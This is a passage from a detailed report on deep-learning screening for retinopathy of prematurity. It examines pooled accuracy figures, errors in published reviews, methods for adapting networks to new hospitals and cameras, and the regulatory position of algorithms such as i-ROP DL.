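Their comparison of countries has a similar problem. Specificity was 98% in eight Chinese studies and 89% in three from other countries, but the difference was not statistically significant. Judging by the table, those three are the development studies of i-ROP DL, ROP.AI and the London networks. All three distinguished normal vessels from pre-plus or plus disease, while the Chinese studies distinguished eyes with ROP from eyes without it, so the lower specificity could be due to the task as easily as to the country.

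### What did the ten tests measure?

The pooled figure mainly reflects how well networks detect ROP in RetCam photographs from East Asia. Eight of the ten studies come from mainland China, and only Rao's Indian study is listed with a second camera. Sensitivity and specificity in that study were both about 91%, below the pooled averages, but one study cannot show that the second camera was the reason. Rao and colleagues also used only images of the temple side of the retina, 37,477 of the 227,326 they had.

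Nikolaidou's pool includes a sensitivity of 98.2% for J-PROP, but that figure doesn't cover new centres or unreadable images. J-PROP's developers took RetCam images from four centres in southern China and split them at random by infant, so the training and test images came from the same centres. They also dropped every image on which the graders could not agree. Graders had classed 588 of the 8,080 test images as too poor to read, and the sensitivity applies to the other 7,492.

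It also applies to single images, while doctors refer infants. J-PROP refers an infant if any image shows a sign of disease, so false alarms accumulate:

| J-PROP's referral decision | Sensitivity | Specificity | Healthy cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per image | 98.1% | 97.4% | 2.6% |
| Per eye | 98.6% | 95.3% | 4.7% |
| Per infant | 98.2% | 93.9% | 6.1% |

The false-alarm rate per image happens to equal the pooled rate. If other networks behave similarly, a hospital that expects 2.6% of healthy infants to be flagged would see more than twice that share flagged. These figures also cover only one visit per infant.

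Other choices probably raised the reported figures. Li's study used only high-quality images. Where a study had tested several classifiers, Nikolaidou and colleagues took the best result. Suppose three networks each have a true sensitivity of 95% and are each tested on 168 diseased images, the number in the 2019 study by Zhang's team. If their errors were independent, the best of the three would score about 96.4% on average. The gain would be smaller in practice, because networks tested on the same images tend to miss the same ones.

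These small gains matter less than what the pooled studies measured, which was whether a network could detect any ROP in an image. Most ROP never needs treatment. A network that detects 95% of all ROP could detect a higher or lower share of type 1 disease, depending on which eyes it misses. Nikolaidou and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithms do not explicitly target the points at which doctors intervene, and suggest that they may work better for triage or diagnostic support than as formal screening tests.

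The review also left out most of the external evidence because it pooled only results for ROP against no ROP. Nikolaidou and colleagues excluded studies that reported only plus disease or vascular severity scores, as most external tests of vessel graders do. Their search ended before the American and Indian test that the AAO summarised and the Rotterdam test by Derks and colleagues, but a later search would probably not have added either test to the pool.

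### Staging results that could not be pooled

Eight of the 14 studies in Nikolaidou's review graded the severity of ROP, with a median accuracy of 90% and a median sensitivity of 89%. The reviewers did not pool these results because the studies defined the task too differently. Some separated mild from severe disease, others separated stages 1 to 3, and J-PROP only detected whether any stage was present. The medians combine results from these different tasks, so they don't measure performance on any one of them.

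Results for individual stages vary more than the median suggests. Tong's system had an accuracy of 88% for stage 1, 94% for stage 2 and over 99% for stages 4 and 5. The last two figures are less impressive than they look, because a program that never diagnosed stage 5 would still be 99% accurate if one image in 100 showed it. Feng's semi-supervised network, trained partly on unlabelled images, had an average accuracy of 78% and detected only 58% of stage 2 images. Hu's network detected ROP with 97% accuracy but separated mild from severe disease with only 84% accuracy.

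### DeepROP in the test set and in the clinic

DeepROP offers the most direct comparison between a prepared test set and clinical use. Its sensitivity was about 97% on a test set with equal numbers of diseased and healthy cases, where it missed 5 of 149 diseased cases, but fell to 85% in clinical use.

Chance in the test set is unlikely to explain the drop, because the 95% confidence interval for 144 of 149 runs from about 92% to 99%. But the clinical figure is also uncertain, and neither Nikolaidou nor Rui Liu gives the number of diseased cases behind it. Neither review mentions a change of camera. The clinical cases may have included milder disease or poorer photographs, so a network's accuracy may fall even where it was developed, for reasons unrelated to a new country or camera.

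DeepROP's grading of severity also changed in clinical use. Its sensitivity for separating severe from minor ROP rose from 88% to 93%, but its specificity fell from 92% to 73%, so it would have graded more than a quarter of the minor cases as severe.

Nikolaidou's pooled estimate uses DeepROP's 96.6% sensitivity from the test set. Replacing it with the clinical 85% would lower the pooled sensitivity only from 95% to about 94%, since DeepROP is one of ten studies. The networks in the other nine might also do worse in a clinic, which is a larger concern. DeepROP's odds of catching a diseased case fell about fivefold, from about 29 to 1 on the test set to under 6 to 1 in the clinic. If the odds for every network in the pool fell that much, the average sensitivity would drop to about 79%. Nobody knows whether they would, and DeepROP may be an unusually bad case.

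In the review's other clinical result, by contrast, accuracy was higher than in development. Zhang's 2022 system separated aggressive ROP from ordinary ROP with 93% accuracy during development and 100% in what Nikolaidou and colleagues call a clinical environment. The clinical test had only 100 images.

Comparisons with doctors also rest on small samples. Liu's 2023 system scored 92% on an additional set of 200 RetCam images, while four experienced ophthalmologists scored between 56% and 76%. On the full test of 2,422 images, the same system recognised ROP with 89% accuracy. Chu and colleagues conclude that such algorithms are no less accurate than experts, but Nikolaidou and colleagues point out that the studies compared them with individual experts rather than a consensus.

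### Errors in the published numbers

Nikolaidou and colleagues report a positive likelihood ratio of 718, which cannot be right. This ratio is the share of diseased images flagged divided by the share of healthy images flagged. With their own figures it is 0.95 / 0.026, or about 37. The 718 is almost certainly the diagnostic odds ratio, which divides the odds that a diseased image is flagged by the odds that a healthy one is:

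(0.95 / 0.05) / (0.026 / 0.974) = 712

The small difference from 718 comes from rounding. Rui Liu and colleagues report nearly the same sensitivity and specificity, along with a likelihood ratio of 31.7 and a diagnostic odds ratio of 611.

The mistake would mislead anyone who used the ratio to interpret a positive result. If 2% of images show ROP, a likelihood ratio of 37 means that about 43% of flagged images show it. With a ratio of 718, 94% would. Nikolaidou and colleagues also misdefine the ratio as the probability of disease after a positive result, which is the positive predictive value.

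Several of the other slips are harmless. The review lists 1,839 true negatives for Rao's study, but the number must be 4,839 to match the specificity printed beside it and the total of 37,057 images. That total mixes units, because Rui Liu and colleagues list the DeepROP and Huang tests as cases rather than images. The table of study characteristics puts the results of J-PROP, i-ROP DL and one of Huang's networks in each other's rows, but the pooled counts for J-PROP match those in its developers' paper.

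The entry for Tong's study is more doubtful. The published sensitivity of 78% is for the network that sorts images into four grades of severity. The published sensitivity, specificity and accuracy are consistent with each other only if about 1,840 images were diseased, and Nikolaidou's table has 1,841. The reviewers seem to have calculated that number from the four-grade results as though they came from a yes-or-no test. Rui Liu and colleagues, however, list 8,992 normal images in the same test, which would leave at most 780 diseased ones. Dropping the study would raise the pooled sensitivity to about 96%, so this error did not make the networks look better.

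The review's text also states that all the studies used the RetCam, which the authors think ensured consistent data and reduced selection bias. But their own table lists a Forus camera for Rao's study and no camera for DeepROP. Using one camera also doesn't reduce selection bias, which depends on which infants and images get into a study. Researchers with a single camera can still choose the clearest pictures. Zhang and colleagues made the same argument five years earlier. Because most of the studies used the RetCam, they provide limited evidence about other cameras.

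Rui Liu's table has errors too. It gives i-ROP DL a sensitivity of 93% for pre-plus or worse and 100% for plus disease, but its developers reported these figures the other way round.

### Why the bias ratings disagree

Reviewers rate a study's risk of bias, meaning whether its result could be wrong even for the infants tested. They separately rate its applicability, meaning whether the infants, images and diagnosis match the ones the reviewers care about.

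Nikolaidou and colleagues used PROBAST, the forerunner of PROBAST+AI. They found a high risk of bias in three of the 14 studies, an unclear risk in nine and a low risk in two. Eleven studies raised high concern about applicability, two were unclear and only DeepROP raised low concern. The participants were among the reasons for high concern in ten of those 11. The reviewers also noted that most studies reported external validation poorly and that none described any control for bias by sex or race.

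Chu and colleagues, using another tool, had high or unclear concerns about applicability in only one of 22 studies, compared with 13 of 14 in Nikolaidou's review. The two sets of studies are too similar for quality alone to explain that gap, so the reviewers must have asked different questions or applied different standards. Nearly all of these studies are relevant to whether a network can recognise ROP in photographs, but Nikolaidou's stricter ratings are more useful for judging whether it will work in ordinary care at another hospital.

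Rui Liu and colleagues rated studies that had excluded low-quality images as having a high risk of bias. They also found that none of the 14 studies they reviewed clearly reported the time between the photograph and the reference diagnosis. ROP can progress within days, so a network could be marked wrong for correctly reading an image taken before the disease appeared.

The reviews also disagree about publication bias, the tendency for favourable results to be published more often. Both used Deeks' test, which checks whether small studies report better accuracy than large ones. Nikolaidou and colleagues found no sign of bias (p = 0.70), while Rui Liu and colleagues found some for ROP detection (p = 0.02). With only 10 or 11 studies, the test can easily miss bias, so Nikolaidou and colleagues' result is not very reassuring. Deeks' test also cannot detect a large external evaluation that a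 developer ran but never published.

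## What makes an algorithm carry over better?

Developers have several methods to limit the loss of accuracy at a new hospital, but the usual evidence for them is a higher score on held-out images from the hospitals that supplied the training images. To show that a method helps elsewhere, researchers would need to test the algorithm with and without it at a hospital that supplied no training images. None of the ROP studies below did this.

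| Remedy | Problem it addresses | Main cost | Tested for ROP at an untouched hospital? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on several hospitals or cameras | Training images that are too alike | Collecting and labelling images | Yes, on 100 images, but with nothing to compare |
| Federated learning | Hospitals that cannot share images | Computing and coordination at each hospital | No |
| Colour correction and style swapping | Differences in colour and lighting | Risk of altering the lesions | No |
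| Vessel maps | Colour, lighting and background | Outlining vessels by hand | Yes, but not against the same network without maps |
| Pretraining on other retinal images | Too few labelled images | A larger network | No |
| A new threshold | Scores that are all too high or too low | Many local infants with disease | Only on the images used to choose it |
| Training on the target device | An unfamiliar camera | A new dataset for each device | No |

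### Mixing hospitals

The most direct remedy is to train on more varied images, so that the network cannot rely on one camera's colours or one hospital's practices. Training on both North American and Nepali images worked well for the stage network. *Research on the construction of an AI diagnostic model for plus disease* describes a similar experiment with two hospitals that both use a RetCam. The data were 1,533 images of 68 infants from Iran and 1,002 images of 52 infants from Lanzhou, China.

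They began by comparing nine network designs on the Iranian images. Accuracy at sorting images into normal, pre-plus and plus ranged from 78% to 94%. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 154 images, which would mean that the most accurate design, VGG19, classified just one more image correctly than ResNet50. The team chose ResNet50 because it needs about a fifth as much computation as VGG19. They did not try the other eight designs at a second hospital, so the comparison cannot show which design carries over best.

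They then trained ResNet50 on each hospital's images and on both sets together:

| Training images | Accuracy on Iranian images | Accuracy on Chinese images |
|---|---|---|
| Iran | 92.1% | 36.6% |
| China | 42.1% | 93.7% |
| Both | 92.6% | 94.6% |

Guessing among three equally common categories would give 33%, so each single-hospital model was close to useless at the other hospital, even though the camera brand was the same. The merged model did well at both hospitals, but it beat the local models by less than one percentage point, within the variation between repeated runs. Nearly all of the benefit came from training on images from the test hospital.

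The accuracy at the original hospital is probably too high as well. The team divided the images into ten parts for cross-validation but did not report keeping each infant's images together. With about 20 images per infant, a split by image would put almost every test infant in the training set too. This problem does not affect the accuracy at the other hospital, so it may explain part of the apparent drop.

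Different grading may explain another part. Five ophthalmologists labelled the Iranian images and three others labelled the Chinese ones, and nobody regraded a sample from both. If the two groups used different thresholds for pre-plus, the merged model could have learned to identify which hospital an image came from and apply that hospital's threshold. That would raise its score at both hospitals but not at a third.

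The team did test the merged model on 100 images from an Indian hospital that had supplied no training data. They report an accuracy of 80% and an AUROC of 0.83. The published precision and recall are enough to work out the counts:

| Reference diagnosis | Graded normal | Graded pre-plus | Graded plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (84 images) | 75 | 6 | 3 |
| Pre-plus (12 images) | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| Plus (4 images) | 0 | 0 | 4 |

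The 80% accuracy means little, because a program that called every image normal would have scored 84%. The model found all four images with plus disease. It recognised only one of the 12 pre-plus images as pre-plus (8%), but it graded eight of the others as plus, which would also lead to a referral. For pre-plus or worse, its sensitivity was 13 of 16 (81%) and its specificity 75 of 84 (89%). A figure caption in the paper gives 56% for pre-plus, which seems to contradict the 8%. The 56% is probably an AUROC, because the caption's three figures (92.8%, 56% and 100%) average to the published AUROC of 0.83.

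These results suggest that the model is usable for referral but overestimates severity. They don't show that merging helped, because the team did not run the single-hospital models on the Indian images. That comparison would have taken little extra work and been the most useful result in the paper.

### Mixing cameras

Rao and colleagues trained their ROP detector on images from two cameras in one Indian programme and reported the results separately. They kept the test infants out of the training set.

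| | RetCam | 3nethra Neo |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 20,536 | 5,446 |
| Test images | 5,783 | 1,706 |
| Sensitivity | 92.5% | 86.2% |
| Specificity | 92.0% | 89.0% |

The published figures imply that the network missed 139 of 1,864 diseased images on the RetCam and 53 of 385 on the Neo, nearly twice the miss rate. Rao and colleagues had aimed for a sensitivity of 93% and a specificity of 85%. They think more Neo images in the training set would improve the Neo results, which is plausible because the network was trained on almost four times as many RetCam images as Neo images.

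The infants may also have differed. By the same counts, 32% of the RetCam test images and 23% of the Neo images showed ROP. The network missed 24% of stage 1 images and 5% of stage 2 and 3 images, so its sensitivity would be lower on a camera used mostly for mild cases. For this to explain the whole gap in sensitivity, stage 1 would have to make up 45% of the diseased Neo images and only 12% of the diseased RetCam images. A difference that large seems unlikely, and it would not explain the lower specificity. A breakdown of the test set by stage and camera would show how much of the gap comes from differences in stage.

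Even so, 86% on the less familiar camera is far better than the 44% and 52% that the North American and Nepali stage networks reached on each other's cameras, though the comparison is loose because the infants and labels differed. The study was also not an external test, since every infant came from the programme that supplied the training images. Most of the study's authors work for the company that makes the software.

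Adding information that does not come from a photograph, such as birth weight, can also make an algorithm less dependent on the camera. *Multisource Machine Learning Model for Detecting Referral-Warranted Retinopathy of Prematurity* (2026) combines retinal images with demographic data from 1,257 infants at 12 North American centres. But these infants weighed 864 g on average at birth, and a model trained on them could learn that heavier babies are safe and miss disease in countries where babies of 1,500 g or more develop severe ROP.

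### Sharing updates instead of images

Mixed training normally requires hospitals to send their images to one place, and privacy rules often make that slow or impossible. Nguyen, Ran and colleagues (2022), in *Federated Learning in Ocular Imaging*, describe an alternative in which the images stay where they are:

1. A central server sends the same starting network to every hospital.
2. Each hospital trains its copy on its own images and returns the updated network.
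3. The server combines the copies into one network and sends it out again, and the cycle repeats until performance stops improving.

The usual way to combine the copies is a weighted average. If hospital *k* has *n*ₖ of the *N* images in total and its copy has the weights *w*ₖ, then:

new weights = sum over all hospitals of (*n*ₖ / *N*) × *w*ₖ

Federated learning can make the training data more varied by making it easier for hospitals to take part, but it does not correct for differences between cameras. If nine hospitals with RetCams and one with a 3nethra have 500 images each, the 3nethra hospital has a tenth of the influence on each average. Nguyen and colleagues cite work in which accuracy fell by up to about 55% when the participants held very different data.

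Lu and colleagues used 5,245 photographs of 867 infants from seven American hospitals to test federated networks, which are trained without the hospitals sharing their images. In most comparisons, these networks detected plus disease about as well as networks trained on the pooled images, with AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.96. The federated network also beat the network trained only on a hospital's own images at four of the seven hospitals, but not at the other three, so a hospital with plenty of its own images may gain little by joining.

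The other study, led by Hanif, used a federated network to compare hospitals. According to Ophthalmology 360's *Standardized diagnosis of image-based diseases may be possible with federated learning*, researchers used its severity score to find differences between hospitals in how doctors diagnosed plus disease and in how severe the disease was overall. Such comparisons could help detect the grading differences that make external tests hard to interpret, without moving the images.

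Both studies only simulated separate hospitals, since the researchers already had all the data. Real hospitals would also need computers for training, compatible software and someone to label the images consistently. As Nguyen and colleagues describe them, neither study included a hospital outside the seven or a second camera. There has been little progress since. *Federated learning for privacy-preserving ophthalmic artificial intelligence*, a review from July 2026, calls ROP an "under-explored use case" and lists the lack of prospective evidence as an important gap.

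### Making images look alike

If a new camera changes colour and brightness, developers can try to undo the change before the network receives the image. The team that described the RetCam's uneven lighting also developed ways to correct it. *Novel Fundus Image Preprocessing for Retcam Images to Improve Deep Learning Classification* (2023) reports higher accuracy for plus disease, stage and zone than with traditional image processing, but only on RetCam images.

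Simple image correction did not stop accuracy from falling to 37% and 42% in the tests between Iran and China. The researchers had resized, denoised and contrast-enhanced every image in the same way to reduce differences in equipment. Either the correction left important differences in the images, or the problem lay in the infants or the labels, which image processing cannot fix.

A more ambitious approach leaves the classifier unchanged and uses a second network to redraw photographs from a new camera in the style of the old one. *Residual-CycleGAN based Camera Adaptation for Robust Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* (2020) applies this to photographs of adults with diabetes from a dataset with five camera brands. The second network learns from unpaired photographs, so the same eye doesn't have to be photographed with both cameras. One part redraws the photograph, another is trained to distinguish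 redrawn photographs from real ones, and a third converts the result back to check that it still matches the original.

This method needs only photographs from the new hospital, not diagnoses. But converting an image can also erase a faint stage 1 line or add one that isn't there. The risk is greater if one camera's images include more disease, because disease then looks like part of that camera's style. No ROP study appears to have tried this method, and any that does should have experts compare the lesions before and after conversion.

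Developers can instead vary the style of images during training, so that the network learns to ignore it. Chen, Zhao and colleagues did this in *SABPI-Net*, using 174,540 images of 13,314 infants from one eye hospital in Shenzhen. They used a Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves. The broadest waves mostly carry colour and shading, while the finer ones carry vessels and edges. In each training image, they changed the strength of the broadest waves to match an earlier image that looked as different as possible. They then trained the network to produce similar internal features for the original and altered images.

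This step raised accuracy on held-out infants from 93.1% to 94.2% in a five-category task. Replacing a small block of waves (3 × 3) worked best. With a 12 × 12 block, accuracy was 93.5%, and larger replacements blurred detail and could shift the optic disc. The gain is small, but the step requires no extra images and adds no work when the network is in use.

The borrowed styles and the ROP test images all came from the same hospital, so it is unknown whether the method helps with an unfamiliar camera. At best, it would help with differences in colour and lighting, but not in scale or field of view.

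### Vessel maps as a first step

Vessel maps remove colour and lighting more thoroughly than colour correction does. They may explain the good results of i-ROP DL in Nepal and Mongolia, but nobody has compared i-ROP DL there with the same network trained on ordinary photographs.

A newer study tested how much information the maps lose. Vahidmoghadam, Ghorbani and colleagues (2026), in *Automated diagnosis of plus form and early stages of ROP using deep*, used the Czech dataset from two RetCam models and an ICON. They first trained a network to trace vessels on 681 images from other datasets, only 50 of them from an ROP collection. They then trained networks to identify stages 0 to 3 from different inputs:

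| Input | Accuracy on 140 images |
|---|---|
| Photograph | 94% |
| Vessel map | 86% |
| Photograph and map merged into one picture | 98% |
| Photograph with the map as a fourth colour channel | 91% |

The map alone did worse, as expected, because it lacks the ridge that defines the stage. Adding the map to the photograph seemed to help when the researchers merged the two, but not when they supplied the same information as a separate channel. With 140 images, the difference between 94% and 98% is only five or six images.

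For plus disease, the network received only vessel maps and reached an accuracy of 99.6%. This result is encouraging in one respect, because the network that traced the vessels had never trained on images from this hospital. But the paper reports no comparison result from ordinary photographs and no separate results for each camera. The researchers also split the training and test data by image, and the 6,004 images came from only 188 infants, so the plus-disease network could have recognised vessels from its training images.

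The main drawback of the tracing step is that someone has to outline vessels by hand to train the network, and a new camera may require new outlines. *Adversarial Vessel-Unveiling Semi-Supervised Segmentation for Retinopathy of Prematurity Diagnosis* (2024) describes a method meant to reduce this work by also learning from images that nobody has outlined. Such images are easy to obtain from a new camera, so this may be a practical way to adapt the tracing step.

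### Do retinal foundation models help?

A foundation model is a large network that learns general features from many unlabelled images. Developers then train it further for a specific task. The best-known one for the retina is RETFound. *From task-specific networks to foundation models in diabetes care* explains that RETFound was trained to reconstruct the missing patches of images with about 75% of each hidden. It learned from 1.6 million retinal images, mostly of adults.

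In principle, a foundation model should need fewer labelled images from a new hospital. *Foundation models in ophthalmology* describes REMEDIS, a Google model. When researchers adapted it to detect macular oedema (swelling of the central retina) on a new device and in a new population, it needed 93% fewer labelled images than an ordinary network. A similar reduction would be useful for ROP because images of severe disease are scarce.

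The ROP evidence is much less impressive. Chen, Zhao and colleagues also compared RETFound with other networks on the Shenzhen images:

| Network | Accuracy | Average sensitivity across the five categories |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 91.0% | 64.2% |
| RETFound | 92.3% | 70.6% |
| Swin-S | 93.1% | 76.3% |
| SABPI-Net | 95.3% | 85.0% |

RETFound outperformed ResNet50, the design used in the study of Iranian and Chinese infants, but did worse than Swin-S, a general-purpose network. This is possibly because RETFound was pretrained on adult retinas, which don't show the border between retina with vessels and retina without them. The comparison also put RETFound at a disadvantage, because pretraining should help most when labels are few, and the networks had roughly 120,000 labelled images to train on. A more relevant test would train each network on a few hundred images from a new hospital and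 measure its accuracy on other infants there.

### How many infants does a new threshold need?

Changing the threshold is the easiest remedy because it is a single number. It works only if the network still ranks the new images well, and ROP.AI did not do so in Australia. A new threshold would not solve the problem with the 3nethra Neo in India either, because sensitivity and specificity were both lower there, and moving the threshold would raise one only by lowering the other.

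Where the ranking is good, the difficulty is finding enough infants with disease. Suppose that a hospital sets the threshold so that it catches about 95% of its diseased infants. The sensitivity among new infants will usually be somewhat lower, and it could be much lower if the first group was small:

| Diseased infants used to set the threshold | Caught in that group | Average sensitivity in new infants | One threshold in 40 would do worse than |
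|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19 (95%) | 90% | 75% |
| 50 | 48 (96%) | 94% | 86% |
| 100 | 96 (96%) | 95% | 90% |
| 200 | 191 (95.5%) | 95% | 92% |

*These figures assume that the infants are independent and that new infants resemble those in the first group.*

About 100 diseased infants are therefore a sensible minimum for setting the threshold. The hospital then needs other infants to check it, because the first group would give too favourable a result. Vahidmoghadam and colleagues give a formula for the number of diseased cases needed to show that sensitivity is above 90%, with a 90% chance of success. If *s* is the true sensitivity:

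*n* = (1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 1.28 × √(*s*(1 − *s*)))² / (*s* − 0.9)²

They report 77 cases for a true sensitivity of 99% and 165 for 96%, but their formula gives 64 and 196. The number of cases needed rises steeply as the true sensitivity approaches 90%, because a smaller difference is harder to detect.

A hospital would need nearly 300 infants with more-than-mild ROP to set a threshold on 100 and check it on another 196. If about 6% of screened infants develop ROP that severe, as in the American and Indian programmes, the hospital would have to screen some 4,900. Rao and colleagues' whole dataset covered 5,944 infants from 11 years of screening across 30 districts. Few hospitals could screen enough infants alone, but several with the same camera could pool their stored images. The shared threshold might not suit each of them equally well.

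A hospital that still has its old camera could instead photograph some infants with both cameras and move the threshold by the average difference in score. It would then need infants with the disease only to check the result.

No ROP study seems to have chosen a threshold for a new camera on one group of infants and confirmed it on another. The Rotterdam test by Derks and colleagues included 66 infants, too few to do both. In Modern Retina, J. Peter Campbell said that an algorithm's effectiveness has to be evaluated separately for each camera.

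### Training on the target device

Developers can avoid a change of camera by training the algorithm on images from the device that hospitals will use. Ortiz and colleagues did this with smartphones. An examiner wears the phone on a headband and holds a magnifying lens over the baby's eye. The equipment costs about $1,000, roughly a hundredth of the price of a wide-field contact camera.

The software finds the circular outline of the lens in each video frame, crops the frame to it and uses a network to pick the clearest frames. A second network then classifies those frames as showing ROP or not. The researchers trained this second network on 1,664 frames, far fewer than most of the networks above were trained on, and penalised missed disease more heavily than false alarms.

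Three ophthalmologists who read the same frames from the 50 test infants had a combined sensitivity of 73.3% and specificity of 75.9%, compared with 93.3% and 55.2% for the network. The network's sensitivity was about 20 points higher and its specificity about 21 points lower, which is what one would expect from a more lenient threshold. These results don't show that it distinguished diseased from healthy infants any better than the doctors did.

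If the network performed the same way among all 512 infants in the study, 29.5% of whom had ROP, slightly under half of the infants it referred would have the disease. Many of those cases would be mild, since stage 1 counted as positive. Some infants with pre-plus disease but no stage lesion counted as negative, although they would meet the usual definition of more-than-mild ROP. To find those infants, a programme would need to train the network on different labels.

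Training a network on images from the target device removes one source of error, but a narrow view and variable focus still make the task harder. The network that Young and colleagues trained on Indian smartphone images had a similarly low specificity of 58.6%, though both studies were small.

Ortiz and colleagues' smartphone videos came from a wide range of phones and three strengths of lens. That variety may have made the network more robust, but they did not report results for each phone or lens, or test the network on a phone model that was missing from the training videos.

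## Has any algorithm been approved or put into use, and for which cameras?

In December 2025, J. Peter Campbell told Modern Retina that no regulator in the United States or Europe had approved an algorithm for ROP. No approval seems to have followed in the year since. Hospitals in Mongolia and China already use such algorithms, but the public announcements don't name the cameras or report the algorithms' sensitivity.

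### The position by country

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has given Siloam Vision's i-ROP DL "breakthrough status", according to *World First* (May 2026), a press release from Orbis International, an eye-care charity that works with the company. This status speeds up the FDA's review but does not permit sale. The release mentions no approval.

Most devices reach the American market through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that a device is equivalent to one already on sale. A device with no equivalent can take the De Novo route, and the first ROP algorithm may well need to. According to Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026), only two of the 86 AI devices that the FDA authorised between April and June took the De Novo route, one for neurology and the other for burn wounds. The count does not include decisions made after June.

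In India, the most likely candidate is Remidio, a Bengaluru company that makes both cameras and software. BioSpectrum India's *Remidio secures CE marking for dual offline ophthalmic AI devices* (2025) reports European approval for its diabetic retinopathy and glaucoma software. BioSpectrum India's *Remidio receives regulatory approval from Karnataka to deploy AI-based tools* describes Indian approval for glaucoma and macular degeneration. All three conditions mainly affect adults, and neither report mentions ROP.

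In China, an ROP algorithm needs a class III certificate before clinical use, and a qualified doctor must make the final diagnosis, according to *人工智能技术辅助早产儿视网膜病变诊疗专家共识(2025)*, a consensus statement by Chinese specialists (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2025). Class III is for the highest-risk devices. The regulator had approved more than 110 deep-learning products in this class by October 2025, according to *多款产品获市场准入 AI医疗器械商业化提速*, an article in the business newspaper 经济参考报 (2026). Some of them read retinal photographs, but the article mentions none for ROP.

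### What an approval covers

Regulators approve software for a stated indication for use, which specifies what the software does, for which patients, and often with which camera. For example, in diabetic retinopathy screening, Nordic Life Science's *Revenio's iCare DRSplus powers first FDA-cleared AI screening tool for diabetic retinopathy* (2026) reported in August 2026 that the FDA had cleared iPredict-DR, which reads images from the iCare DRSplus camera. The clearance applies to adults with diabetes who have not already been diagnosed with diabetic retinopathy, according to PharmaShots' *iHealthScreen Reports FDA Clearance of iPredict-DR for Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*.

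A new camera can require new clinical evidence. AEYE Health's diabetic retinopathy software also works with a tabletop camera, but the FDA based its clearance for a handheld camera on two prospective studies. Retinal Physician's *FDA Clears AI Device for Portable Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* reports a sensitivity of 92% to 93% and a specificity of 89% to 94%, and says the software produced a result for more than 99% of patients. In the Rotterdam test of i-ROP DL, by contrast, about a quarter of visits lacked a readable image of both eyes.

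The American device database lists the 3nethra neo as a camera for infants under 55 weeks' postmenstrual age (AccessGUDID, *DEVICE*), but the camera's paperwork does not cover the algorithm. A hospital could therefore use the camera as intended and still have no approved software to read its pictures.

Campbell said that the FDA wants the data supporting an approval to resemble the images and infants the algorithm will be used on. China's review guidance for such software, *深度学习辅助决策医疗器械软件审评要点*, also focuses on generalisation, along with data quality and clinical risk.

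Siloam Vision plans to seek FDA approval for i-ROP DL on the RetCam first. Its US grant, described in NIH RePORTER's *Validation of artificial intelligence (AI) based software as medical device (SaMD)*, includes a test on a cheaper camera from Forus Health. If the FDA approves the software for the RetCam, the company could then apply to add the Forus camera through the 510(k) route.

### Why autonomous use needs stronger evidence

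Siloam is seeking approval for two uses. In the assistive version, an ophthalmologist makes the diagnosis from the images and the vascular severity score. In the autonomous version, the photographer gets the answer "refer" or "repeat in one week". No doctor looks at the images if the answer is "repeat in one week". After "refer", an ophthalmologist reviews the same images remotely, so a false alarm takes up the doctor's time but doesn't put the baby through another examination.

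A doctor using the assistive version can overrule a low score when the vessels are plainly abnormal. But doctors may also trust a wrong score, so the developer has to show that doctors do better with the score than without it. An autonomous algorithm has to be safe by itself, because nobody checks its negative results. Its developer therefore needs evidence from the full range of infants a programme would screen, including those whose images are poor.

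If the algorithm misses an infant, the next weekly examination may catch the case. According to the ClinicalTrials.Veeva registry entry *Validation of i-ROP DL to Detect More Than Mild ROP*, preliminary work suggests that infants usually reach more-than-mild ROP two to four weeks before doctors diagnose disease that needs treatment. With a sensitivity of 85% per examination and three chances, the algorithm would miss 0.3% of these infants every time (0.15³) if its errors were independent, and 15% if it repeated the same error each week. The true figure should be in between.

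This protection is weaker where disease is already severe at the first examination, as it was in 47% of the larger Turkish infants who needed treatment. If the algorithm misses one of these infants, the infant waits a week, well beyond the recommended 72 hours.

The economic case for autonomous screening is also untested in practice. A cost analysis by Morrison and colleagues found it cheaper than screening by doctors and equally effective, but *Current Trends in AI and Eye Disease Diagnostics* notes that this result was modeled rather than measured in a prospective study. Campbell thinks AI that assists doctors may have more impact, partly because autonomous screening carries medicolegal risks.

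### Siloam Vision's two registered studies

Both studies use stored images from e-ROP, the multicentre American telemedicine study.

| | Autonomous screening | Reader study |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does the algorithm detect more-than-mild ROP? | Does the score help doctors diagnose plus disease? |
| Sample | 1,284 infants | About 300 eyes, one per infant: 60 plus, 120 pre-plus, 120 neither |
| Camera | RetCam Shuttle | RetCam 3 |
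| Reference standard | Diagnosis from the images | Majority of five experts |
| Poor images | Eligible | Excluded |
| Status | Completed | Active, no longer recruiting |

*Neither registry entry includes results, and none seem to have been published elsewhere.*

The autonomous study is listed in the registry as ending in March 2025. Its main strength is that it accepts examinations of any image quality. Trained technicians took the pictures using a fixed protocol, much as they would in an autonomous programme. But the reference diagnosis also comes from images, which can miss disease outside the frame, and the e-ROP bedside examinations could have been used to check for it. According to Veeva, all the infants weighed less than 1,251 g at birth, so the study cannot show how well the algorithm works in the heavier babies who develop severe ROP in other countries.

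In the reader study, about 16 ophthalmologists grade every eye twice, first without the score and then, roughly four weeks later, with it. The main outcome is how well they rank eyes with plus disease above the rest. Because everyone grades in the same order, practice could explain part of any improvement. Giving half the readers the score first would have separated the effect of practice from that of the score. The main analysis also counts a "non-inferior" result as a success, which would show only that the score did not make doctors appreciably worse.

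There is some earlier evidence that the score helps. In *Use of an Artificial Intelligence-Generated Vascular Severity Score Improved Plus Disease Diagnosis* (2024), Coyner, Young and colleagues gave it to 11 experts, nine of whom had practised for at least ten years, as they read RetCam images. The newer study includes ophthalmologists with as little as one year's experience of ROP, who may benefit more from a second opinion.

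The grant's targets for autonomous screening are 85% sensitivity and 85% specificity for more-than-mild ROP, and over 95% sensitivity for disease that needs treatment. In the American and Indian tests, i-ROP DL met the target for type 1 ROP but fell just short on sensitivity for more-than-mild ROP. However, that sensitivity was calculated per examination, and whether the target is per examination or per infant is not specified in NIH RePORTER.

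The grant's first aim was to update and retrain i-ROP DL and to finalise its image-quality check, so the version that reaches the FDA may differ from the one in the published tests. Retraining could improve the results, but could also change the scores enough to make the old threshold of 2.9 wrong. The company's new studies should show whether the retrained version still works on the RetCam. A hospital with a 3nethra or an ICON would need that version tested on its own camera.

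### Where hospitals already use algorithms

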